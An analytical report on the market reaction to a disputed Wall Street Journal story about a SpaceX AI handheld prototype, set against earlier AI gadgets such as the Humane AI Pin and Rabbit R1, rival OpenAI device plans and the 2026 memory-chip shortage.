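Qualcomm's shares rose about 3% after the Journal published its report, then lost the whole gain by the close on 1 July. They fell as much as another 4.5% on 2 July, though some coverage dates that fall to the day of the denial. Chip shares in general fell much further than Qualcomm's on both days, so it is hard to say how much of either fall was related to SpaceX.

### Prices on 1 and 2 July

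Qualcomm shares closed at $184.79 on 30 June. They rose nearly 3.4%, to about $191, after the Journal's report, then fell after Musk's denial, according to 东方财富网's *SpaceX“造AI手机”传闻带飞高通* (2026). The denial came about an hour and a half before the market closed. International Business Times' *Qualcomm Stock Slips After Musk Denies SpaceX AI Device Used Snapdragon Chips* (2026) gives the closing price as $181.92, down 1.55% on the day and about 4.8% below the day's high.

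| | 1 July | 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | –1.55% | –3.5% (mid-afternoon) |
| Semiconductor index | –6.3% | –5.4% |
| S&P 500 | –0.2% | 0.0% |
| SpaceX | down more than 7% | up more than 2% |
| Apple | +1.8% | +4.8% |

The index figures come from two Straits Times reports, *Wall Street ends choppy session lower as tech shares drop* (2026) and *Dow jumps to record closing high after soft US jobs data* (2026). The SpaceX figures come from 钛媒体's *美股收评* for the first day and 每日经济新闻's *美股收盘* (2026) for the second.

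### Which day the 4.5% fall belongs to

The 4.5% figure appears in StockStory's *Why Qualcomm (QCOM) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026), posted at 3:35 p.m. New York time on Thursday 2 July. It reports that the shares fell 4.5% in the afternoon session, then partly recovered to $175.60, which it puts at 3.4% below the previous close. These figures fit only Thursday's trading, because $175.60 is about 3.5% below Wednesday's close of $181.92 but 5% below Tuesday's close of $184.79.

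中财网's *马斯克否认SpaceX用高通AI芯片 QCOM股价重挫* (2026) repeats the same figures but wrongly dates them to Wednesday. International Business Times wrongly dates Wednesday's trading to Tuesday. Financial News' *SpaceX Reportedly Developing an AI Smartphone, but Musk Denies It* (2026) reports that Qualcomm jumped 3% "despite Musk's denial", but the jump came before the denial, and Qualcomm had already closed lower when the article appeared at 7:25 p.m. in New York.

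The date matters because widely traded shares usually respond to public news very quickly, so a fall within minutes of the denial would look like a reaction to it. StockStory's article appeared 25 hours after Musk's post. The article still lists the denial first among the causes of the fall, which it describes as a reversal of earlier optimism. But Qualcomm had ended Wednesday below its pre-report price, so there was no gain left to reverse, at least in the plain share price.

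### Whether a 3% rise was unusual

Economists use a method called an event study to judge whether news moved a share. They first estimate how the share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with the market:

expected move = a + (b × the market's move)

Here *a* is the share's average drift and *b* is how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Both are estimated from a period before the event, often 100 to 250 trading days long. The actual move minus the expected one is the "abnormal return", which is then compared with the share's usual unexplained variation. An abnormal return more than about twice that variation would happen by chance on roughly one day in 20.

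StockStory counts 22 moves of more than 5% in Qualcomm's shares over the past year, which is about 9% of the year's roughly 252 trading days.

1. 22 ÷ 252 is 8.7%, so about one day in 11 had a move that large.
2. On a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, 8.7% of values lie more than 1.71 standard deviations from the middle. A standard deviation is a measure of typical variation.
3. If 5% is 1.71 standard deviations, one standard deviation is 5 ÷ 1.71, or about 2.9%.
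4. A 3% rise is therefore only about one standard deviation. The curve implies a move at least that large, up or down, on about 30% of days, or 77 days a year.

The same calculation for the other moves gives:

| Move in Qualcomm's shares | Standard deviations | Days a year with a move at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55% fall at the close, 1 July | 0.5 | 150 |
| 3.4% rise at the high, 1 July | 1.2 | 62 |
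| 4.5% fall at the low, 2 July | 1.5 | 31 |
| 7% rise, April 2026 | 2.4 | 4 |

By this measure, the moves in Qualcomm's shares on both days in July were ordinary. The 3.4% rise may look bigger than it was because it is measured at the day's high. If a price moves at random, its daily high reaches a given level about twice as often as its closing price does.

### Why the normal curve is only a rough guide

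Share prices have more extreme days than a normal curve predicts. If Qualcomm's daily moves followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2.9%, the stock would close more than 10% up or down about once in six years. The daily prices in Stoculator's *QUALCOMM Incorporated (QCOM) NASDAQ* include six such days in the six weeks from 24 April to 5 June 2026.

Large moves also come in clusters. In the 21 trading days up to 23 April, Qualcomm's closing price never changed by as much as 3% in a day. It changed by more than 5% on 17 of the next 34 trading days, which would be most of the 22 such moves StockStory counted for the entire year. The standard deviation of daily changes was about 1.4% in the calm period and about 6.4% from 24 April to 17 June, so 2.9% is an average that describes neither period well.

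A 3.4% rise in Qualcomm's shares would have stood out in early April, when it would have been nearly two and a half times the usual variation. In late May it would have been about half the usual variation, and few people would have looked for a reason. The start of July was probably more like late May, since the shares were still moving by 3% or 4% on most days in mid-June.

These are also total moves, while a proper event study would first remove the part due to the overall market. And because the news broke during the day, the daily figures include trading from before it came out. The stronger evidence that the report moved Qualcomm is that the shares rose when the story came out. Minute-by-minute prices would test this much better than daily ones.

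### The fall in chip shares

Qualcomm's shares fell about 1.5% on 1 July. Even after the denial, they beat the semiconductor index, which fell 6.3%, by almost five percentage points. But they did 1.3 points worse than the S&P 500, which fell 0.2%. Qualcomm's abnormal return is therefore positive or negative depending on which index it is compared with.

Neither comparison is obviously right. The heaviest selling was in memory chips and chipmaking equipment. 第一财经's *美股收跌* (2026) records falls of more than 10% for SanDisk, Micron and KLA, but only 1.2% for Nvidia. Qualcomm mostly makes chips for phones, so one might expect it to fall less than the index. But its 1.55% loss was worse than expected only if it normally moves less than a quarter as much as the index. It had also fallen on 30 June, when chip shares rallied, so the index was a poor guide to Qualcomm's shares that week.

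The pattern was similar on 2 July, when Qualcomm was down about 3.5% in mid-afternoon and the index closed down 5.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed after June nonfarm payrolls* (2026) reports falls of 4.3% for AMD and nearly 10% for Marvell, neither of which was involved in the SpaceX story, so that story was hardly needed to explain Qualcomm's fall. The index was still up about 78% for the year, and Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management told Reuters that investors were probably taking profits.

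StockStory also cites Qualcomm's removal from several Russell indexes, which forces funds that track those indexes to sell the shares. This probably mattered more in the previous week. The Russell indexes normally change after the close on the fourth Friday of June, which was 26 June, and funds try to trade as close to the change as possible. International Business Times reported that Qualcomm's shares fell for a fourth session in a row on 1 July, so the decline began on the day of the index change. Some of the selling may have continued into July, but it can't easily explain a sudden drop on the afternoon of 2 July.

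### SpaceX and Apple

SpaceX fell more than 7% on 1 July, the largest move of the three companies, but the dispute is very unlikely to explain most of that fall. At the IPO price, 7% of SpaceX was worth about $124 billion. A denial could remove only the value investors had given to the device, and they are very unlikely to have valued an early prototype that might never go on sale at anything near that amount.

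The same day, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to sell its spare AI computing capacity, which gave investors a better reason to sell SpaceX shares. Renting out computing capacity is SpaceX's fastest-growing source of income, so Meta would be a new competitor. Meta's shares rose 8.8%. 钛媒体 does not give a cause for SpaceX's fall, and the Meta report is only a plausible explanation.

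An event study of SpaceX would be nearly worthless. The shares had traded for only 12 days before the report, too few to establish how they normally moved, and those days were unusual. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported that index funds had to buy the shares within 10 trading days, whatever the price. It also reported that the research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half its value at the IPO price. When investors disagree that much about a company's value, its shares can move a lot on little news.

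SpaceX shares fell again on 7 July, by 6.83%, on the day the company joined the Nasdaq-100 index, 陈 (2026) reported in *纳指重挫1.2%，芯片股血流成河*. The fall was nearly as large as the one on 1 July, and the device was no longer in the news. Amy Wu Silverman, a strategist at RBC Capital Markets, said in the same article that newly listed shares are naturally more volatile.

Apple's share price showed no sign that investors feared a new rival. It rose 1.8% on 1 July, in line with other large technology companies: Microsoft gained 3%, Amazon 1.4% and Google's parent company 1.3%. Its 4.8% rise the next day coincided with a Nikkei Asia report that Apple planned five new iPhone models. Musk's denial could also have helped by removing a competitor, although Apple's shares had not fallen after the report of the device.

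### The April 2026 jump

Qualcomm's shares had already risen on a similar story that spring. On 27 April, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, wrote on X that Qualcomm was helping to develop a chip for an OpenAI phone. The shares rose about 7% just after the market opened, according to Briefs' *Qualcomm Surged 7% On A Report It's Building Smartphone Chips For OpenAI* (2026). None of the companies had confirmed the story.

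The larger reaction makes sense because Kuo described a chip partnership with mass production planned for 2028, while the Journal's sources described an early prototype with no launch date. Kuo also made his claim under his own name. Qualcomm's shares had risen 11% the previous trading day after a calm period, so investors may also have been inclined to buy.

Qualcomm's shares lost most of their April gain within hours. By noon, Versace (2026), in *Qualcomm Rises Early, Comes Down to Earth on OpenAI Speculation*, had attributed the decline to the distant date and doubts about whether OpenAI wanted to compete with Apple and Samsung. According to Stoculator, the shares peaked about 8% above the previous close, at $161, and ended the day less than 1% above it, at $150.26.

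The April jump faded without anybody denying the story, so some of the July jump might have faded without Musk's denial. The denial very likely sped up the slide on 1 July, but the chip sell-off and investors' ordinary second thoughts were also pushing prices down.

### What traders could have known

The rise on 1 July is reasonable evidence that some traders took the Journal's report seriously, or at least expected others to. It doesn't show how seriously, because a 3% rise could reflect near certainty about a small chip order or a slim hope of a very large one. Traders who planned to sell within minutes also didn't need an opinion about the device.

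The size of the rise suggests that traders weren't calculating very carefully. Qualcomm has a little over a billion shares, so an extra $6 a share added more than $6 billion to its value. If Qualcomm made $50 profit on each device, which is only a guess, SpaceX would have to sell more than 120 million devices to justify that increase. A week earlier, Qualcomm had announced a target of more than $15 billion in annual data centre revenue and a supply deal with Meta, and StockStory reports that its shares rose just 4.3% on that news. Some buyers in July may have been betting more generally that AI companies would want Qualcomm's chips.

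These price moves don't show whether investors saw a prototype. The people who bought Qualcomm after the report had read the same article as everyone else, and they would have bought whether its sources were right or wrong. The later selling doesn't show it either, because traders would have seen the same two-word post from Musk whether it was true or false.

Qualcomm's shares fell for three sessions in a row before the Journal published its report. A rise would have been better evidence for the report, since it could have meant that people with private knowledge of a deal were buying. The fall counts only slightly against the report, because a few chips for a prototype would have been worth almost nothing to Qualcomm, so anyone who knew about them had little reason to trade.

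## What happened to other dedicated AI devices

By the time the Journal's report appeared, two well-known AI gadgets had failed, giving SpaceX examples of what can go wrong. OpenAI, a competitor, was working on several AI devices of its own.

### Why an AI company might want its own device

Most people use Grok on phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and both companies take a share of subscriptions sold through their app stores. Apple's standard rate is 30% in a subscriber's first year and 15% after that. xAI launched SuperGrok, its main paid plan, at $30 a month. At that price, one subscriber who signs up inside the iPhone app is worth:

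| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber pays | $360 | $360 |
| Apple takes | $108 | $54 |
| xAI keeps | $252 | $306 |

Over three years, Apple collects $216 per subscriber. A million such subscribers would cost xAI $216 million in commission, which is substantial but small compared with the $6.4 billion that SpaceX's AI division lost in 2025.

The saving also wouldn't pay for a phone. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a forecast from the market research firm IDC that the average smartphone will cost $682 in 2027, more than three times the commission saved. SpaceX could avoid Apple's share much more cheaply by getting people to subscribe on Grok's website, so the commission alone is a poor reason to build hardware.

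SpaceX's prospectus describes the risk of removal from the app stores, which is harder to put a dollar figure on. The Next Web says SpaceX would avoid both the fees and the restrictions with a device that ran neither iOS nor Android.

Probably the best reason for a company to build its own device is that its assistant could do more. On an iPhone each app is isolated from the others, so the Grok app can recommend a restaurant but can't open a booking app, read the screen and press the buttons. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*, explains that having its own phone would give OpenAI control over permissions, over what runs in the background, and over how the camera and microphone feed information to the AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly developing its own smartphone chips with MediaTek and Qualcomm*, the analyst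 Ming-Chi Kuo similarly thinks a phone that carries out tasks, rather than running apps, requires full control of both the operating system and the hardware.

An AI assistant with full control of a phone may still need other companies to allow it in their apps. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone built with the manufacturer ZTE. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had all the access the phone could give it, and could look at the screen and operate other companies' apps. The phone cost 3,499 yuan, or about $500, and the small first batch sold out quickly. Within days, users reported trouble with their WeChat accounts. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and then restricted it in financial apps and some games.

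A SpaceX device would have the same problem. Even if AI makes apps unnecessary, as Musk has predicted, a taxi company would still have to send the car, and it could refuse orders from a machine it doesn't trust.

### The Humane AI Pin

Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, began shipping the AI Pin in April 2024. It was a small square device that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. It had no screen, but could project text onto the wearer's palm with a laser. The Pin cost $699, plus $24 a month for the AI service and a separate phone number with data on T-Mobile's network. A buyer paid $987 in the first year and still needed a phone for most things.

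Reviewers found that Humane's AI Pin answered slowly and often wrongly, got hot and ran out of battery too soon. Its projected text was hard to read in daylight. Marques Brownlee, one of the most popular technology reviewers on YouTube, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. In June 2024, Humane told owners to stop using the charging case because its battery might catch fire.

Humane sold fewer than 10,000 Pins, according to The Next Web. Such figures usually come from internal sales data that The Verge obtained in August 2024, which put shipments at about 10,000. Since May, customers had returned more Pins than they had bought, and about 7,000 were still with customers. "Fewer than 10,000" is therefore a fair description of sales after returns. Humane had hoped to ship 100,000 in the first year.

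On 18 February 2025 HP announced that it would pay $116 million for Humane's software, its patents and many of its staff. SiliconANGLE describes the deal as a sale of assets, which is more accurate than The Next Web's description of it as an acquisition of the company, because HP did not take on the Pin. Ten days later Humane switched off its servers, and the Pins could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions. Only people who had bought one in the previous 90 days or so could get a refund. Investors had put more than $230 million into Humane, about twice what HP paid.

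Humane's AI Pin had a Snapdragon processor and its own operating system, two of the features that the Journal's sources attributed to the SpaceX prototype. The similarity makes the reported design sound realistic, since a company has built something like it. It also makes the Snapdragon detail weaker evidence for the report than it first appears, because anyone who remembered the AI Pin could have guessed it.

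### The Rabbit R1

The Rabbit R1 is closer to what the Journal described, because it is handheld. Rabbit, another start-up, announced it in January 2024 as a small orange device with a touchscreen, a scroll wheel and a camera, for $199 and no monthly fee. Its selling point was what SiliconANGLE calls a "Large Action Model", software meant to operate apps for the owner. At launch it worked with four services: Spotify for music, Uber for rides, DoorDash for food and Midjourney for pictures. Reviewers found even those unreliable and complained about the battery and wrong answers. Many asked why it wasn't an app.

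Mishaal Rahman, a journalist who specialises in Android, got hold of the R1's software and ran it on an ordinary Android phone. Rabbit objected that its version of Android was heavily customised and that much of the work ran on its servers. This was true, but it did not explain why customers needed a separate device.

Rabbit called its software rabbitOS, and most buyers would have assumed it was a new operating system. If SpaceX did describe a "proprietary operating system" to investors, as reported, it may have meant something equally modest, such as Android with Grok in place of the home screen.

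The Next Web reports that the Rabbit R1 had 100,000 pre-orders but only about 5,000 active users after five months. Both numbers come from Rabbit. Its founder, Jesse Lyu, gave the second in a September 2024 interview with Fast Company, and other outlets took it to mean people who used the R1 on a given day. A daily count leaves out occasional users. If everyone who still used an R1 did so once a week, 5,000 a day would mean 35,000 people. That is an extreme case, but a daily count of 5,000 doesn't establish the common conclusion that 95% of buyers had abandoned the device. Such low daily use was still a bad result for a device people were supposed to carry everywhere.

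Rabbit outlasted Humane and released a redesigned version of its software in September 2025. By sales alone, the R1 did about ten times as well as the AI Pin. Its $199 price probably explains much of the difference, since it is low enough for a curious person to try it.

### How much the failures still prove

The Next Web blames both failures on asking people to carry a second gadget that did less than the phone they already had. Another explanation is that both devices depended on the AI models of early 2024, which were slow and unreliable at carrying out tasks. Today's models are far better, so the same hardware would now be much more useful.

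Better models don't give people a reason to carry a second device, though, because they improve phones just as quickly. Anyone with an iPhone can already talk to Grok in an app. A separate handheld has to offer something the app can't, which neither company managed in 2024.

Meta has had more success with a different kind of device. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes smart glasses with Meta, reported sales of more than 7 million pairs in 2025. The glasses take photographs, play sound and answer questions, and they connect to the owner's phone rather than replace it. Some people would buy them as sunglasses with a camera even if the AI were mediocre. So there is a market for AI hardware, but sales of the glasses are weak evidence of demand for a handheld, which competes with the phone for pocket space.

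### Rival devices in December 2026

Few of the devices that people describe as rivals are on sale.

| Device | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's smart glasses | On sale, in the millions | Sales figures from the manufacturer |
| ByteDance's Doubao phone | Sold as a limited preview in December 2025 | A product that people bought |
| OpenAI's smart speaker | In development, release planned for 2027 | OpenAI confirms that it is developing devices, and the details come from press reports |
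| OpenAI's phone | Rumoured for late 2027 or 2028 | An analyst and unnamed suppliers |
| Apple's pin or pendant, and glasses with cameras | Reportedly under consideration in July 2026 | Press reports |
| SpaceX's handheld | Reported as an early prototype, denied by Musk | The Journal's unnamed sources |

OpenAI's project is the most advanced of those not yet on sale. In 2025 the company announced that it would buy io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*, 2026). OpenAI's first device is supposed to be a speaker. Bloomberg described it as having a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own (relayed in Constantin, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, 2026), and later reported that it would be doughnut-shaped and cost more than $300.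 In February OpenAI was also developing a smart lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July OpenAI still planned to unveil its first device in 2026 and release it in 2027 (Mendes, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*, 2026).

That lawsuit has produced better evidence about OpenAI's plans than any leak. Apple sued in July, accusing OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain trade secrets about upcoming products, manufacturing and suppliers. OpenAI denies this. In an October court filing, OpenAI said it was "developing a new family of devices designed for the AI era", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), which republishes Bloomberg's text. OpenAI also told the court that a former employee had sent more than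 a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device, including images of the hardware, to personal accounts.

The case could still slow OpenAI down. At a hearing on 14 October, the judge, Edward Davila, said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. Two weeks after the hearing, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

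OpenAI hired hundreds of people from Apple, and a competitor eventually took part of its device project to court. No similar hiring or litigation has come to light at SpaceX, which makes a project on that scale there unlikely.

#### The OpenAI phone

The phone is a much shakier story than the speaker, even though Kuo put his name to it. The details have changed repeatedly since April:

- Kuo's April report, the one that briefly lifted Qualcomm's shares, also named MediaTek as a chip partner and Luxshare as the only manufacturer, with mass production in 2028.
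- By May he thought production could start in the first half of 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first hardware play might be a phone*. Android Authority adds that MediaTek had become the leading candidate to supply the chip.
- On 19 November the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* reported that FIH Mobile, part of Foxconn, had won an order to assemble the phone. Another Chinese outlet, Cailian Press, expected it in late 2027 or 2028. Keverenge writes that Luxshare was still involved, but as a supplier of components.

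Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI's Reported AI Phone*, notes that *Securities Times* relied on supply-chain sources. The Next Web's 1 July article comparing SpaceX with OpenAI still gave the April version, with Qualcomm and a 2028 date.

Kuo's sales estimates vary even more. Fortune (2026) reports that he projected shipments of 300 million to 400 million a year, more than the 247 million iPhones that IDC expects Apple to ship in 2027. Keverenge reports Kuo's estimate as 30 million for 2027 and 2028 combined. Kuo may have meant the larger number for a distant future in which everything goes well, but even 30 million would be remarkable for a company that has never sold a phone.

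The OpenAI phone may still be real, since real projects often change suppliers and dates. But using it as evidence that "everyone is building one", and therefore that SpaceX probably is too, supports one unconfirmed report with another.

Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, offers firmer support. He told Fortune that Qualcomm is working with "pretty much all" of the AI companies trying to build a successor to the smartphone. He named OpenAI and Meta but declined to name others, and SpaceX could easily be one of them. However, Amon was talking about wearables such as glasses, pins and pendants, while the Journal described a handheld device.

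### Apps, carriers and factories

A phone with a new operating system starts without apps. Developers don't write for a system with few users, and people don't buy a phone that lacks their bank's app. Microsoft spent years and billions of dollars trying to solve this problem. It bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion the next year, and Windows phones disappeared soon after.

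IDC's forecast for 2027 shows little room for phone operating systems other than Android and iOS. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) puts shipments at 660 million Android phones, 247 million iPhones and 46 million phones running HarmonyOS NEXT, Huawei's own system. HarmonyOS NEXT would have a little under 5% of the market. Huawei got that far with an enormous home market, long experience of making phones and a strong reason to persist, since US sanctions had cut it off from Google's services. SpaceX has none of these advantages in phones.

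Keverenge considers a customised version of Android the natural starting point for OpenAI, and the same applies to SpaceX. Android's basic code is free, but a company that wants Google's app store and services must accept Google's conditions. Amazon did without them on its 2014 Fire Phone, which ran a modified Android with Amazon's own app store. The phone sold poorly, and Amazon took a charge of about $170 million within months.

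If the device makes calls, it also needs access to mobile networks. Each network has its own tests for new phones, and in the United States most people buy phones through a carrier, often in monthly instalments. SpaceX's plans for its own phone service might eventually solve this, or might make the carriers less willing to help. Humane, a small company, got around the problem by buying service from T-Mobile, but its customers had to pay for a second phone line.

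SpaceX's biggest advantage over Humane and Rabbit appears to be manufacturing, since it already makes satellite dishes in large numbers. But a slim phone, unlike a dish, has tightly packed parts that come from specialised suppliers. Most of OpenAI's reported suppliers also supply Apple, and they give their best prices and earliest deliveries to customers who order tens of millions of units.

A prototype needs very little of this. Qualcomm provides phone makers with reference designs, which are nearly complete phones they can adapt. A small team could put one in a slim case, load a Grok interface and show it to investors.

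### The memory shortage

Memory chips for phones have also become scarcer and more expensive since the AI Pin and the R1 were released. Phones use DRAM to hold what they are working on and NAND to store files and apps, and AI data centres use huge quantities of both. IDC (2025) explains that the main manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved limited factory space to the more profitable chips for AI servers, leaving less for phones. IDC (2026) reported that by August memory costs had risen by more than 300% in a year.

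IDC's December forecast puts the increase in the average price of a smartphone at 28.7% for 2026, followed by 16.5% for 2027. With a 2027 average of $682, those increases imply averages of about $585 in 2026 and $455 in 2025.

This doesn't mean that the same phone will cost 29% more. 凤凰网 attributes the rise partly to manufacturers passing on their costs and partly to the disappearance of cheap phones, which raises the average even if no price changes. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, or from 42% of the market to 19%. To see how much that matters, suppose those cheap phones cost $150 on average:

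1. For the overall average in 2025 to be $455, the other 58% of phones must have cost about $676.
2. At the same prices but with the 2027 mix, 19% at $150 and 81% at $676, the average would be a little under $580.
3. The change in mix alone would therefore account for more than half of the rise from $455 to $682.

That is probably too high, because some phones left the cheap group only because their prices rose above $200. Still, people buying an expensive phone face a smaller increase than the headline suggests. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30%.

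Established companies struggle to get enough memory. Amon, whose company sells chips to most of them, said in February, "We just wish there was more memory" (China Daily (2026)). A newcomer with no order history would be among the last to be supplied. The problem would be worse for a device that ran large AI models itself, as Musk's January description implied, because the models have to fit in the device's memory. A device that sent every question to a data centre could work with less.

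On the other hand, a SpaceX handheld would probably be a premium product, and that end of the market is declining less. Gangwar reports that IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, against 15.8% for Android phones. SpaceX also buys a lot of computing equipment for its data centres and may have better contacts with memory suppliers than most start-ups do, although using chips in handsets would leave fewer for its servers.

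IDC does not expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028. If SpaceX showed investors an early prototype in spring 2026 and took another 18 months to two years to finish it, the device would go into production while memory was still scarce.

### A prototype and a product

The rush into AI devices makes it more plausible that SpaceX built a prototype. Its main AI competitor had paid $6.5 billion for a hardware team, and investors considering SpaceX's shares could reasonably have asked how it planned to respond. A prototype would have been an inexpensive way to answer them. The failures of Humane and Rabbit are weak evidence against a prototype, since companies build prototypes partly to find out whether their own devices would fail in the same way.

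The same rush also makes a mistaken report somewhat more likely. AI phones were a popular subject by spring 2026, and an investor who saw a slide about future devices might have remembered it as something more definite. The activity at other companies therefore supports the Journal's story less than it seems to, and it can't replace evidence from the meeting itself.

To sell a finished product, SpaceX would have to persuade people to replace their phones or carry a second device, either find developers for a new system or accept Google's terms, and buy memory in the worst market in years. Money would help with some of this, but Microsoft and Amazon had plenty of it and their phones still failed. The reported warning to investors that the device might never go on sale was sensible.
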